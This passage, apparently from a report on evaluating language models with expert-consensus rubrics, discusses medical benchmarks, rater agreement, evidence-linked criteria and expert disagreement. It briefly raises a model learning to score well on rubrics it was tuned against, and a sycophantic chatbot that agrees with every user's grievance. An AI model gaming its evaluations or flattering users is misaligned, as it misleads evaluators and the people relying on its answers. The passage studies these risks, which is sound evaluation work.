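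In a more demanding comparison, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied diabetes advice in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. They had six senior UK clinicians answer 144 questions about patients' glucose readings. A system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 without being told its source, and nobody rated their own answers. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. The gap was largest for empathy (1.06 points) and smaller for clinical accuracy (0.56).

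Raters correctly identified the source in 81% of their ratings, so the blinding did not work well. The AI's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the overall difference, but the effects of length and authorship are hard to separate when the answers differ this much in length.

The raters also agreed poorly about accuracy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.27 across all the answers but only 0.05 among those written by clinicians. So the raters agreed somewhat that the AI's answers were better, but hardly at all about which of their colleagues' answers were good.

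Overall scores can also hide a serious weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of research papers. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall than the top-rated human reviewer, and the AI reviewers raised more significant points, but their points were less often correct. An editor might prefer the AI's review only if they had time to check each point.

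HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 test of clinical tasks, is the comparison closest to this report's subject because physicians wrote its criteria. At least three physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each task, according to the abstract on Wizwand. Physicians from matching specialties also answered every task, with web access and no time limit. They scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals.

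OpenAI deliberately included extra tasks on which its recent models did poorly, which should have lowered GPT-5.4's score. But according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, and their feedback becomes rubrics. If developers used similar rubrics to improve the model, it may have learned to write answers that score well on them. A doctor answering a colleague's question has had no such practice, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean that the doctors left out more than half of what mattered.

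### Can criteria recognise an answer better than any expert's?

Criteria combined from several experts, like questions merged from many financial reports, can reward an answer that no single expert would write. For example, if nurses agree on five points but each typically includes only three, a model that includes all five does better by the nurses' own standard, as long as the patient can use all five.

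A system that applies experts' criteria consistently can also outperform those experts. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a long line of research in which simple fixed rules often outperformed clinicians' unstructured judgment. Yu and colleagues attribute part of MYCIN's success to this consistency. After someone added a rare disease to MYCIN, the program checked for it in every case. By contrast, five of the nine other prescriptions for the patient with tuberculous meningitis failed to treat the disease.

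Criteria are much worse at capturing a merit that nobody foresaw. Suppose the dizzy patient's record shows that the pharmacy supplied tablets of twice the prescribed strength, and a model's reply acknowledges the dizziness, explains the error and names the warning signs. On the earlier rubric, this reply gets 14 of 20 points, or 0.70, because it doesn't ask about missed or doubled doses. The nurse's ordinary reply gets 1.00, even though any nurse who read both would see that the model's reply was better.

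Experts can often recognise a better answer than they would have written, so it helps to have them compare whole outputs as well. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), evaluators check an AI's work against a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. They also compare AI outputs in pairs, on a scale where the professional's work scores 1,000 and an AI can score higher if its work is better. Both methods require people to inspect every output. It takes less work to have experts compare a small sample of answers each time a new model appears, and to revise the rubric wherever its ranking differs from theirs.

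Experts may still fail to recognise an answer that is ahead of their own knowledge. For one of the meningitis cases, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent specialty journals. An evaluator who had not read them could have mistaken good advice for an error.

### Linking criteria to published evidence

One way to guard against shared mistakes is to require a source for each criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. Fourteen clinicians worked with a collection of about 40,000 documents and an LLM-based checking tool.

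They also checked that each source applied to the patient, for example that the age group and laboratory units matched. They made the wording of each criterion as strong as its source, so that an answer would not have to call a result "diagnostic of" a disease when the evidence was only "suggestive of" it. A critic can look up the passage behind any of these criteria. If a guideline changes, the team can find the affected criteria, but has not yet tried to.

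The test still depends on consensus, since some of the linked sources are consensus statements. The links also make it depend on which documents the team collected. Most were Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues warn that answers based on equivalent international guidance may have lost credit. Physicians still had to judge whether an answer applied the evidence properly, and they agreed least on this, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.69.

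The method can also reward citing evidence more than using it. On cases built from real laboratory reports, where the prompts did not ask for sources, the ten models earned an average of 37% of the points for applying evidence to the patient but only 17% of those for stating the relevant rule and naming a source.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) ties its criteria to systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. It takes 3 points off an answer that claims much more certainty than the review supports, which is a useful addition to criteria drawn from good expert answers. Its rubrics are still one author's drafts, though, because the physicians have not finished reviewing them. A link to evidence shows where a criterion came from, but someone still has to check that the author read the evidence correctly.

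### Checking criteria against outcomes

The most direct test of a criterion is whether people do better when answers meet it. Such a test needs many participants when the bad outcome is rare. Suppose 2% of patients like the dizzy one are seriously hurt in a fall, and a warning in the reply would halve that. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would test only one criterion. Leaving the warning out of half the replies would also be hard to justify.

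Researchers can use a more common outcome instead, such as whether patients can say afterwards when to call emergency services. That would take far fewer people, but it assumes that patients who understand the warning will act on it.

A single outcome can also be too narrow a standard. In the MYCIN study, Specialist 5 covered every treatable microbe but won approval in only 42.5% of ratings, while Specialist 1 missed one and won approval in 62.5%. Specialist 5 did better on coverage, but a doctor who prescribed every available drug to every patient would also have had a perfect record. The evaluators could also consider overprescribing and other microbes that might have been present, so their judgment added to the laboratory result.

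### Keeping disagreement visible

Teams can also report how experts' judgments varied, not only the consensus. In the three sets of software ratings that He and colleagues examined, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus on every criterion. A team could publish one score for the agreed items and another for the disputed ones. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* proposes that anyone who publishes an answer key from disagreeing experts should also state what level of accuracy the experts' disagreements allow.

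This requires several experts to judge each answer, which wasn't possible in the life-cycle assessment project. The spread also doesn't show whether the experts disagreed about values or one of them misread the answer. A developer who trains a model on the grades usually needs a single reward for each answer, so the disagreement is lost unless the developer decides how to use it.

Where experts fall into recognisable schools of thought, a team can keep a separate rubric for each. For the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers, one rubric could require an answer to say it comes from an AI, and the other could omit that requirement. An answer might then score 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other, and a developer would learn more from those two scores than from their average of 0.75.

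Each school needs enough members to distinguish a shared view from one person's habit, so separate rubrics multiply the number of experts needed. They can also protect bad practice, because any group with its own rubric can declare its answers good. Separate rubrics are easiest to justify when a fact about the user determines which one applies. In the diabetes study, 15 of the 23 written safety comments concerned the UK health service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, and 13 of those 15 were about the AI's answers. Advice on these drugs could be right in one country and wrong in another, so a rubric for each health system would make sense.

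### Using consensus only for clear failures

The easiest remedy is to use consensus criteria only for failures that nearly every expert would reject, such as an invented source or advice to ignore fainting. The choice of panel then matters much less, and the method works even in fields where experts disagree about the best answer.

However, such criteria do little to show which of two adequate answers is better. The ten models Zhao and colleagues tested averaged 0.976 on clinical safety, leaving little room to distinguish them, and the researchers warn that such scores do not mean the answers would be safe in practice. In the diabetes study, raters flagged major safety concerns in three of 432 ratings for the AI and three of 432 for the clinicians, too few to show which was safer.

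Limiting criteria to clear failures would also leave out harms that experts find hard to identify. The two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, so a rule requiring strong agreement would exclude it, and a chatbot that agreed with every user's grievance could pass. A team can avoid this by passing only outputs that are free of the agreed failures, while still scoring the disputed qualities and reporting the experts' disagreement beside each score.
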